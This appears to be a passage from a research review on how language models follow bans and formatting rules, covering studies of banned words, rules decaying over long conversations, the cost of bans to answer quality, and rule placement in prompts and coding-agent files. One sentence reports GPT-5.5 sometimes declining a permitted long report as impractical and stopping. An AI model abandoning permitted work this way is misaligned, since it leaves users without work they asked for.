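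The fourth step remains. Even if the "not" doesn't fully cancel the effects of naming the word, a ban can still make the word less likely through other instructions the model has learned to follow. Determining whether a ban backfires requires a comparison with the same prompt without the ban. If a model writes a banned word 40% of the time but would write it 90% of the time without the ban, it often fails to comply, but the ban still reduces the word's use.

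### Default probability and the violation curve

Rana (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana published the first results in January 2026 and replaced all the figures in November, after correcting several errors and rerunning every experiment. The test uses 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, including idioms, facts and common-sense statements with a missing word. For example, the model has to name the largest planet in the solar system without using the word "Jupiter". The model answered each prompt 16 times with the ban, giving 40,000 answers.

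Rana's measure of default probability, *P₀*, has to allow for different forms of the target word. A word can appear with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and its first few letters can also begin a longer word. The measure therefore adds up the probabilities of all the spellings, each multiplied by the probability that the word ends there:

*P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends after that spelling)*

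The share of answers that break the ban rises with *P₀*, and Rana fits this curve to it:

*violation rate = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

The function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the default probability is 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives a violation rate of 6.5%. If the default probability is 0.9, the number is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, which gives 38.6%. The table compares the curve with the observed rates.

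| Default probability | Prompts | Observed violation rate | Curve at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The curve fits the general trend but misses the jump in the last row, where the observed rate doubles. Part of the mismatch may come from prompts with a default probability close to 1, for which the curve gives about 45%. Individual prompts also vary widely around the average, so the curve is a poor guide to whether a particular ban will work.

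In the last row, the model would have given the target word at least 80% of the time without a ban, and it still gave the word 44% of the time with one. That is a high failure rate for a simple instruction, but the ban cut the word's frequency by roughly half.

Developers can also lower the default probability by changing how they train a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported that the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, banned these creatures along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), the company also removed the training reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered creature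 words out of its training data. If those changes work, the ban will be much less necessary.

### Backfire or weak suppression

To find out why bans fail, Rana divided the prompts into 624 failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and 1,876 successes. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of the failures and 12.8% of the successes, or about one prompt in six overall. These figures include even tiny increases, some of which may be numerical noise.

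In the other 73% of failures, the ban either lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 (39.9% of all failures) or had little effect (32.9%). Most failures are therefore cases of weak suppression. Among prompts where the word's default probability was at least 0.8, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. At those averages, a word that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.05 when the ban works and to 0.76 when it fails.

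Rana acknowledges that some of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, because a banned word can only be the most likely answer if its probability is still fairly high. The same problem affects the evidence for backfire. In failures where the word's default probability was low, the ban typically raised it, but a word that starts at 0.05 could hardly become the model's top answer otherwise. These cases show that backfire happens, but they can't show that it is the usual effect of banning an unlikely word.

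Rana found that the model paid more attention to the banned word than to the "not" before it in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. This pattern has been proposed as an explanation for backfire, but it can't explain why some bans fail, because it is about as common when they succeed.

The more informative differences are in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Both raise or lower a word's raw score, which the model later converts into a probability. For words with a high default probability, the final layer's feed-forward network added 9.7 points to the banned word's score in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention subtracted 1.2 points in successes and 0.8 in failures. With all other scores unchanged, the combined difference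 of about 3 points would multiply the banned word's odds by more than 20.

Rana then tested whether these late layers affect the outcome by copying their internal values from a run without the ban into a run with it. When the ban worked, copying the values from either of the last two layers raised the word's probability by 0.24 to 0.38, so those layers had been lowering it. When the ban failed, the same copying lowered the probability by 0.11 to 0.14, which suggests that the ban had been raising it. However, the test used equal numbers of prompts from each row of the table above, while 70% of all failures are in the last row. It therefore gives too much weight to unlikely words, for which a failed ban nearly always raises the probability.

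Rana advises banning a word without naming it, for example by banning all cities instead of "Paris", but the experiments did not test this. They also covered only one small model and single-word answers, so a larger model writing a full paragraph could behave differently.

### Ironic rebound

Mann and colleagues claim that language models show *ironic rebound*, meaning that banning a word makes it more likely to appear. They gave nine open models prompts containing a topic, an instruction such as "do not mention sheep" and up to 1,024 tokens of other text, which was either topic-related material, grammatical filler or repetition. They then measured the probability that the next token would be the banned word.

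In eight of the nine models, the banned word was much more likely soon after the ban than after a long stretch of other text. The ninth, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, showed little of this effect or even the reverse. Related text produced the strongest effect and repetition generally the weakest.

Mann and colleagues use a weak baseline: they treat the banned word's probability after the longest texts as its natural probability, assuming the ban has worn off by then. But any recently mentioned word tends to be more likely for a while, so "do mention sheep" might well produce the same pattern. In the eight models that showed rebound, the effect halved within the first quarter of the range of text lengths, as expected from an ordinary recent mention. The researchers also define a score that compares the ban with a neutral prompt, which is the comparison needed to show that bans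 backfire, but they don't use it for their main rebound figures.

Several of the models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, had no instruction tuning either, so they were not trained to treat "do not mention sheep" as an instruction rather than as ordinary text about sheep. The study is good evidence that naming a word can briefly make it more likely, but much weaker evidence that a chat model told to avoid a word will write it more often.

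In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of closely related words, the ones that come to mind first. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models describe the words on 194 Italian cards in at most 30 words. Without seeing the forbidden words, Gemma 3 4B avoided them and their related forms in 34.0% of its descriptions. When the prompt listed them and told the model to avoid them, the share rose to 91.2%. For gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning switched off, it rose from 24.7% to 72.2%.

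If naming forbidden words generally made models more likely to use them, these figures should have fallen. Listing the words in the prompt also worked far better than trying to suppress the forbidden concepts inside Gemma without listing them, which reached only 55.7%. The Taboo results don't rule out backfire on individual cards, but they are evidence against it as a general explanation of why prohibitions fail.

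### Rules to omit and rules to include

A ban that works in the first reply may fail later in a conversation. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that this happens to *omission* rules, which forbid something, but not to *commission* rules, which require something. The study consists of 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helps investigate a fictional software failure and, at turn 2, reads a policy document with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checks the summary against every rule.

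Gamage's headline result is that compliance with omission rules fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with commission rules stayed at 100%. The omission figures come from one rule, the ban on bullet points, in one model, Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each length. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four of the 12 models. Gemma 4 31B, one of the four, obeyed every rule in every trial when no tool descriptions were added. The table gives the other three models' compliance at turns 5 and 25, also without added tool descriptions.

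| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
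| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell in Mistral and Qwen by far more than chance would explain. But compliance with most other bans held steady, and models followed some requirements poorly. Qwen, for example, included the required audit tag in fewer than half of its summaries at every length. The distinction between omission and commission therefore fits some rows well and others hardly at all.

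Default probability may better explain which bans failed. Chat models tend to put technical summaries into bulleted lists, and a summary of a software failure is a natural place for a code block. By contrast, such a summary may well contain no "however" even without a ban. Gamage ran no trials without the rules, so the default probabilities are unknown, but the bans that failed are probably the ones that went against the models' strongest tendencies.

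Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the gap because the study classes both the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number as hard. That classification is debatable, since a model can meet the requirement by copying the number once, anywhere in the summary, whereas a single bullet point breaks the ban.

One proposed reason why requirements should last longer than prohibitions is that obeying a requirement leaves an example in the conversation. When a model follows a rule to begin with "STATUS:", the word stays in the conversation as an example for the next reply. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, because a reply without bullet points looks the same whether or not they are banned. If the model breaks the ban, however, the bulleted list stays in the conversation as an example of the banned format.

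Nemotron's results are consistent with this. Its compliance with all three requirements rose between turn 5 and turn 25, as expected if complying in one reply makes the model more likely to comply in the next. Gamage favours another explanation, that the growing conversation draws attention away from the policy document, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. One could test this by replacing the model's earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones. If bullet points still returned after 25 turns, their presence in earlier replies could not be the cause.

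### Why a ban on commas can hold

Other results make prohibitions look unusually robust. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether three models still obeyed bans on commas and listed words when they also had to solve a maths problem. Compliance with the comma ban fell by 11 percentage points in one model and did not fall in the other two, while compliance with the ban on listed words did not fall in any of them.

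Prohibitions apply to every token. Mittal suggests that this helps the model comply, because it has a constant opportunity to enforce the rule, while Gamage suggests that it makes compliance harder, because the model has to override its habits repeatedly. Neither experiment tests these explanations directly, and the results are easier to reconcile through the differences between the tasks.

Each of Mittal's prompts required a single reply, so the model had no long conversation to keep track of and no earlier violations to imitate. Nearly all the bans in Gamage's conversations, except the one on bullet points, were also still being followed at turn 5. Mittal's samples are also small, with six prompts for each kind of constraint, repeated with three different sets of maths problems. Two bad replies out of 18 would produce the 11-point loss, and a modest real effect could easily go unnoticed.

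How likely a model is to use a word or punctuation mark by default explains only part of how reliably it obeys a ban on it. A ban on an arbitrary word is easy to obey because the model may have little reason to use that word. But commas appear in almost any paragraph, and in tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B still obeyed a comma ban in 99.2% of its answers and Qwen2.5-7B in 97.5%. Llama obeyed a ban on colons only 65.8% of the time, because it kept writing headings like "Step 1:".

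How well a model obeys a ban may also depend on whether it has a good alternative. A writer can avoid a comma by using "and" or starting a new sentence, but when a prompt asks for the largest planet and bans "Jupiter", any other planet is wrong. Two words or characters with the same default probability could therefore differ greatly in how easily a model can avoid them. Rana's curve can't show this difference because all of its prompts were chosen to have one natural answer.

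### Saying what to write instead

If a ban is hard to obey because it offers no alternative, an instruction that names one, such as "use numbered lists," should work better than "don't use bullet points." *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed coding rules more than 99% of the time when the rules matched their usual way of writing code, and markedly less often when they didn't. The paper suggests replacing "do not use Y" with explicit steps for using Z, but doesn't test this.

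*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) provides a limited test. In its experiments, models play people with a given attitude to risk, which can spill over into answers on unrelated matters. Telling the model where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere contained the spillover in more cases than a plain prohibition did. There were only 31 cases for each instruction, and on one task the better instruction worked in three of five.

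Giving a model an alternative does not guarantee that it will follow a prohibition. The rule against bullet points in Gamage's policy document also told the models to use numbered lists, yet they broke it more often than any other ban. Some of those failures may have been numbered lists with bulleted details underneath, which the checker would count as violations. Even so, after 25 turns Qwen correctly used numbered lists, a clear and familiar replacement, in only one summary out of ten.

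### What obeying a ban costs the answer

Obeying a ban can make the rest of the answer worse. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without bans on punctuation, lists or common words. GPT-4o compared each pair of answers and rated how thoroughly each one covered the topic. The table shows how much the bans changed the average rating for three of the seven models.

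| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −31.0% | −71.0% | −23.5% |
| Colons | −28.3% | −44.3% | −17.0% |
| Semicolons | −25.6% | −41.5% | −12.8% |
| The word "the" | −24.2% | −50.7% | −20.4% |
| "However", "therefore" and similar words | −22.5% | −36.5% | −16.0% |
| Bullet points and other lists | −16.8% | −18.4% | −2.8% |

Banning semicolons made the answers much less thorough, even though a thorough explanation is easy to write without them. Banning lists, which forces a model to reorganise its usual answer, did the least damage. The difficulty of writing under each ban therefore can't fully explain the losses.

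A judge might prefer longer answers, so the researchers also checked the content. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of the unrestricted answers and looked for them in the restricted ones, which contained 49.8% of those claims on average. Two unrestricted answers to the same question wouldn't share every claim either, so the ban doesn't account for all of the missing claims. But ten human raters who did not know which answers were written under a ban also found the restricted answers less comprehensive, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen.

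Larger models did no better. Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7% on average, compared with 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.0% for GPT-4o-mini. None of the seven models is a 2026 frontier model, so current frontier models may do better.

Instruction tuning appears to cause much of the effect. The versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral without it changed by −8%, +7% and −11% on average under the same bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models a few templates for thorough answers, and that banning any common element makes a model abandon the template and give a much shorter reply. However, the untuned models' answers were less thorough even without the bans, so they also had less room to get worse.

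Even a ban on opening phrases can have this effect. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to leave out openings such as "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. Thoroughness fell by 40.4% for Qwen and 17.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The damage from these bans is easy to miss without an unrestricted answer for comparison. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the bans seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss in comprehensiveness was 23.4%. A reader may not notice that a short, clear and correct answer about vaccines leaves out half of the explanation.

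Models can often write a fuller answer under the same ban if they first write freely and then rewrite the answer to comply. In one example, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words without restrictions and in 55 words when it could not use "the". When it wrote freely and then rewrote its answer to remove the word, the result had 323 words. Across ten questions and two bans, this two-step method raised the share of the original length that was preserved from 49% to 96% for Llama, from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen.

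Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to plan a thorough answer when they receive the ban and the question together. But the rewriting prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the one-step prompt lacked. Adding that instruction to the one-step prompt would show how much of the recovery comes from writing a draft first.

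## Salience: how prominent the instruction is

*Salience* is how prominent an instruction is in the prompt. A model can follow an instruction that appears alone in a prompt but miss the same instruction on line 128 of a long file. Prompt writers can change an instruction's salience by moving it, labelling it (for example, with "IMPORTANT"), repeating it, or adding or removing other rules.

Salience should be defined separately from compliance. If an instruction counted as salient because models tend to follow it, "models follow salient instructions more often" would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Suppose a developer moves a rule from line 128 to line 2 and compliance doesn't change. If salience is defined partly by position, this is evidence that salience matters less than expected, whereas under the circular definition the developer could only conclude that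 line 2 wasn't a salient place.

### A formatting instruction and a second task

In March 2026, Mittal tested whether models still follow a formatting instruction when they are given a second task. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, using six prompts for each of 15 types of constraint. A typical task is to write an article about conflict in sports teams, all in capital letters. Mittal then added a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or a set of one, three or five school maths problems. Across all conditions, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B answered more than 8,000 prompts.

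Another version of the prompts put the constraint at the top, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Each cell in the table gives the compliance rate with the ordinary prompt, followed by the rate with the heading and reminder.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
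| Trivia question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% → 94.8% | 77.4% → 92.2% | 86.2% → 93.3% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Three maths problems | 71.1% → 95.6% | 84.4% → 100% | 84.4% → 100% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

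With the ordinary prompt, every added task lowered compliance. Mittal reports losses of 2 to 21%, and those in the table range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. DeepSeek followed the formatting instruction more often with three maths problems than with one, so more work did not always mean a larger loss. The figures for five problems are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.7% to 79.6% for o4-mini. With the label and reminder, every compliance rate was at least 90% and higher than the same model's rate with no added task.

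The formatting instruction also made the models worse at the added task. With one maths problem, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. Mittal highlights a larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without a formatting instruction to three problems with one. The extra work alone does not easily explain this fall, because o4-mini scored higher, at 53.7%, with five problems.

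### Required endings

An *end-of-response constraint* is one that the model can meet only at the end of its answer, such as a required last sentence. Mittal found that compliance with these constraints fell the most when the prompt included an added task. With one maths problem in the prompt, compliance with a required final phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 points for each of the other two models. Compliance with the bans on commas and on listed words barely changed.

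Each model gave only 18 replies for each type of constraint, so a 50-point drop is nine replies. If the same prompts failed each time, three of the six prompts account for the whole drop.

Mittal also treats JSON output and an exact number of bullet points as end-of-response constraints. Compliance fell by 50 points for Llama on the first and by 44 for DeepSeek on the second. Neither fits the definition, because JSON has to wrap the answer from its first character and a bulleted list can appear anywhere. Compliance with writing everything in capitals, which applies from the first word, also fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models, so the drops are evidently not limited to constraints on the end of the answer.

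Mittal's explanation comes from research on *prospective memory*, people's ability to remember to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. In this account, the instruction loses its influence because the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else by the time it reaches the end of its answer. This is plausible, but Mittal's own examples suggest another cause. One prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finishes with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker failed the response because the response as a whole didn't end with "Peace!". To pass, the model would have had to put the summary before the song, although the user asked for the song first.

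Mittal read 187 failures in which the model did the added task correctly but broke a constraint that it had met without that task. Mittal classified 169 of them as cases where the model followed the constraint in one part of its answer and dropped it in another. DeepSeek, for instance, rewrote a sentence without commas as instructed, then used two commas in its arithmetic. This is a clear violation, because the prompt banned commas from the whole response. The rap song is closer to a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. In both cases the model applied the instruction to less of the text than the checker did.

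Some models leave out required endings even when the request is clear. In Gamage's tests, for example, Qwen 3.5 usually omitted the required audit tag.

### What the reminder contributed

Mittal recommends always adding a reminder when a prompt combines formatting instructions with a complex task, but the rates of 90 to 100% may not be due to the label and reminder alone. The two versions of the prompts differed in more than salience, because Mittal made the labelled version by extracting the constraint and dropping the original writing task. For example, the ordinary prompt might ask for an entire article in capitals plus the answer to a trivia question, while its labelled counterpart asked only for the answer to a trivia question, in capitals.

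The answers were therefore much shorter. With a trivia question, they averaged 558 tokens for the ordinary prompts and 248 for the labelled ones. With one maths problem, the averages were 624 and 317. A shorter answer has fewer places to break a rule, and when there is only one task, it is clear which part of the answer the rule covers.

This could also explain why the labelled prompts did better than the prompts with no added task, which still required the article. Mittal takes that result as a sign that ordinary prompts underestimate what models can do, but one would equally expect it if the labelled prompts were easier. Mittal acknowledges changing several things at once in the labelled version without testing them separately.

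A smaller experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of the reminder. The models wrote a short paragraph on a neutral topic under one, two, three or five constraints, with zero, one or three maths problems to solve as well. Half of the prompts ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions, but the two halves were otherwise identical. The table gives joint compliance, averaged over the 12 combinations of constraint count and problem count.

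| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 82.8% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.5% | 79.2% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7% | 94.2% | +2.5 |

In the main experiment, the label and reminder together had seemed to add 13 to 18 points. Here the reminder added 2 to 6 points, and since each percentage is based on about 120 prompts, even those gains could be due to chance. For single combinations, the reminder's effect ranged from a 30-point gain to a 30-point loss, but each combination had only ten prompts per setting, so 30 points is a difference of three replies.

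A reminder may still help more in cases this experiment didn't cover. With only one constraint, the models had little room to improve, because even with three maths problems and no reminder, o4-mini complied 94% of the time, DeepSeek 80% and Llama 100%. Mittal also left out JSON and required final phrases, which were among the properties that had suffered most, because they conflict or overlap with other constraints.

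The wording of the reminder probably matters too. Mittal's reminder pointed back to the instructions without repeating them. The 2024 benchmark MMMT-IF, described in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), spread up to six requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points across three models. With that kind of reminder, the model doesn't have to find the requirements among earlier messages. Mittal's constraints were already together in one prompt, so a reminder could help less.

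None of these experiments isolates the effect of the label "IMPORTANT". A fair test would keep the writing task in every prompt and compare the effects of adding the label, the reminder, both or neither.

### Many rules at once

Each rule added to a prompt makes the others less prominent. It also lowers joint compliance for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and whether it breaks one rule has no bearing on whether it breaks another. The probability that it follows all *n* rules is then *pⁿ*. If *p* is 95%, the results are as follows:

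| Number of rules | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint compliance | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |

With 80 rules, this model breaks only four on average, but it almost never follows all 80 in one response. Breaking at least one rule therefore doesn't prove that the model disregarded the list. To follow all 80 even half the time, it would need to follow each one 99.1% of the time.

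In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt set a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a first word and a closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows how often a response satisfied every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
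|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

This drop happens partly because each added rule is another chance to fail. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's 93.8% rate of perfect responses with 10 rules corresponds to following each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would write a perfect response 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% of the time with 80. Its actual rate with 40 rules was 23.8%, which corresponds to 96.5% per rule. So the model got worse at following individual rules, though it still followed nearly all of them. The decline per rule may be somewhat steeper than these figures suggest, because the five harder rules about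 structure make up half of a list of 10 but only an eighth of a list of 40.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of calculation in *When Instructions Multiply*. They measured how often models followed each of 15 instructions alone and alongside others. For ten instructions, multiplying the rates for instructions given alone gave a prediction of how often models followed all of them that was off by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying each instruction's rate when given alongside others was off by only 2 points. Failures are therefore close to independent, but each instruction is harder to follow when others are present.

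Vasileva also found only a weak tendency for constraints to fail together, with an average correlation of 0.067. Each added constraint cut the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, a single model with a 40.7% pass rate on each constraint would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The observed rate is probably higher because the average combines very different models, and the strong ones produce most of the perfect responses. GPT-5.5's joint compliance first dropped below 50% at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

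It is less clear why a rule becomes harder to follow when others are added. The rules may compete for the model's attention, but following one rule can also make another harder to satisfy. In a coding test by Harada and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The other rules included adding a licence notice and documentation to the code, and these additions may have contained long lines. If so, making the line limit more prominent would not have helped much.

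Rules that all have the same form avoid some of these problems. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models for a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly all the required words until the list reached 150 or more, and then included a smaller share. GPT-4.1's share fell steadily, and Llama 4 Scout's fell sharply almost at once. When 500 words were required, the best model included 68% of them. Adding rules still changed the task as well as the prominence of each rule. With 500 required words, o3's reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so the required words would have made up roughly a third of the text if o3 had included them all.

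Those limits are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), from Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test around May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company raised the number. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. The newer models also failed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes explained that such a report was impractical and stopped.

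Models can handle 5,000 rules in one test but not 80 in another, and much of the difference comes from the scoring. Arize counts the share of words included, so a model that leaves out about 50 of 5,000 words still scores 99%, while Eliav would score the same output as a failure. Including a word is also among the easiest constraints, since the model can do it once, anywhere in the text.

The number of rules a model can handle also depends on how often they apply. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, meaningless text and rules for replacing one word with another. The model still made 95% of the replacements correctly with 37 or 38 rules, but when every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19 rules at that accuracy.

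### Position and layout

Research on long documents has often found that models use information at the beginning or end better than information in the middle. Evidence is mixed on whether the same is true of instructions.

In tests by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, a required word's position in the list hardly mattered when the list was short. With 150 to 200 required words, models missed noticeably more from the last third of the list than from the first. Beyond 300, the difference shrank again as models missed words throughout the list. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and its pass rate (average correlation 0.029). The direction of the bias can also depend on the model. Kutomanov cites an experiment with 3 to 20 required words in which GPT-4 favoured words early in the list and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones.

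*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rule's position affects how reliably models follow it when programming. It gave 31 models coding tasks with five rules each, such as a maximum line length or a documentation style. On everyday programming tasks, models followed the middle rules less reliably than those at either end, even though the prompts were only a few hundred tokens long. This pattern did not appear on problems from programming contests. On both kinds of task, models followed the first rule most reliably when all five came in one message, and the last rule most reliably when the user introduced them one at a time.

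The last rule may have an advantage mainly because no later revision can break it, rather than because it is more prominent. When the user gives rules one at a time, the model revises its code after each one, and a revision can break a rule the code followed before. Introducing rules separately raised joint compliance by 3 to 4.5 points on the everyday tasks and about 8 on the contest problems. But it also led to more code that failed its tests, so a user who cares mainly about working code may prefer to give all the rules at once.

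Eliav compared putting the whole list of rules in the system message with putting it in the user message. With 160 rules, moving the list to the user message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer could gain several points from the right placement, but would have to test each model to find it.

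The formatting of the list mattered even less for most models. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, flowing prose, a table and Markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points), and no format was best overall. Format had a large effect only on Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 80 rules, it did 10.7 points worse with prose than with plain text and 15.0 points worse with a table. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only what appeared to be a fragment of the model's private check of the rules. That looks more like a malfunction than a failure to notice the rules.

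The most careful test of layout concerns the files that developers write for coding agents, programs in which a language model edits software by itself. The agent reads the file at the start of each session and should follow its rules throughout. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) required every new or changed function to begin with the comment "// @tracked", a rule that no agent would follow by accident. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. The full study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. The table shows the main comparisons, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

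| What McMillan varied | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two plus separate files for subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For file length and the contradicting rule, the data favour no effect over a sizeable one by about ten or twenty to one. The results for position and the number of files are weaker, making only differences above about 6 points unlikely, so moving a rule from the bottom of the file to the top might still help a little. But changing the file's layout probably won't raise compliance from 64% to 95%, at least with a rule like this one.

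The task made a much larger difference. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page and to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each further function lowering the odds by 5.6% on average. If that decline were steady, a compliance rate of 80% at the start would fall to about 63% after 15 more functions.

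The decline was uneven. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test. A rule may lose influence as the agent's own code accumulates after it, much as some prohibitions weaken over a long conversation. But the decline could also reflect the kinds of functions being written, because agents tend to write different kinds early and late in a session, and some kinds had much higher compliance than others.

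## When the surrounding text contradicts the instruction

When a user asks a model to answer in Russian and it later answers in French, the cause may be an in-context pattern (its earlier replies were all in French), a conflicting instruction (another message asked for French), or distance (the user asked for Russian forty turns ago and hasn't mentioned it since). A long conversation can easily contain all three at once, so researchers build artificial conversations to separate them.

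### An instruction against a pattern

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) wrote conversations in which the model seems to have ignored its instruction from the start. In one trial, the system message describes the model as a helpful assistant. In the first user message, the user tells the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA", then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The reply, written by the researchers but presented as the model's own, is "EU". Without commenting on this, the user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the scripted reply is "EU" again. After eight such replies, the user asks one more factual question, and the model writes its own answer for the first time. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

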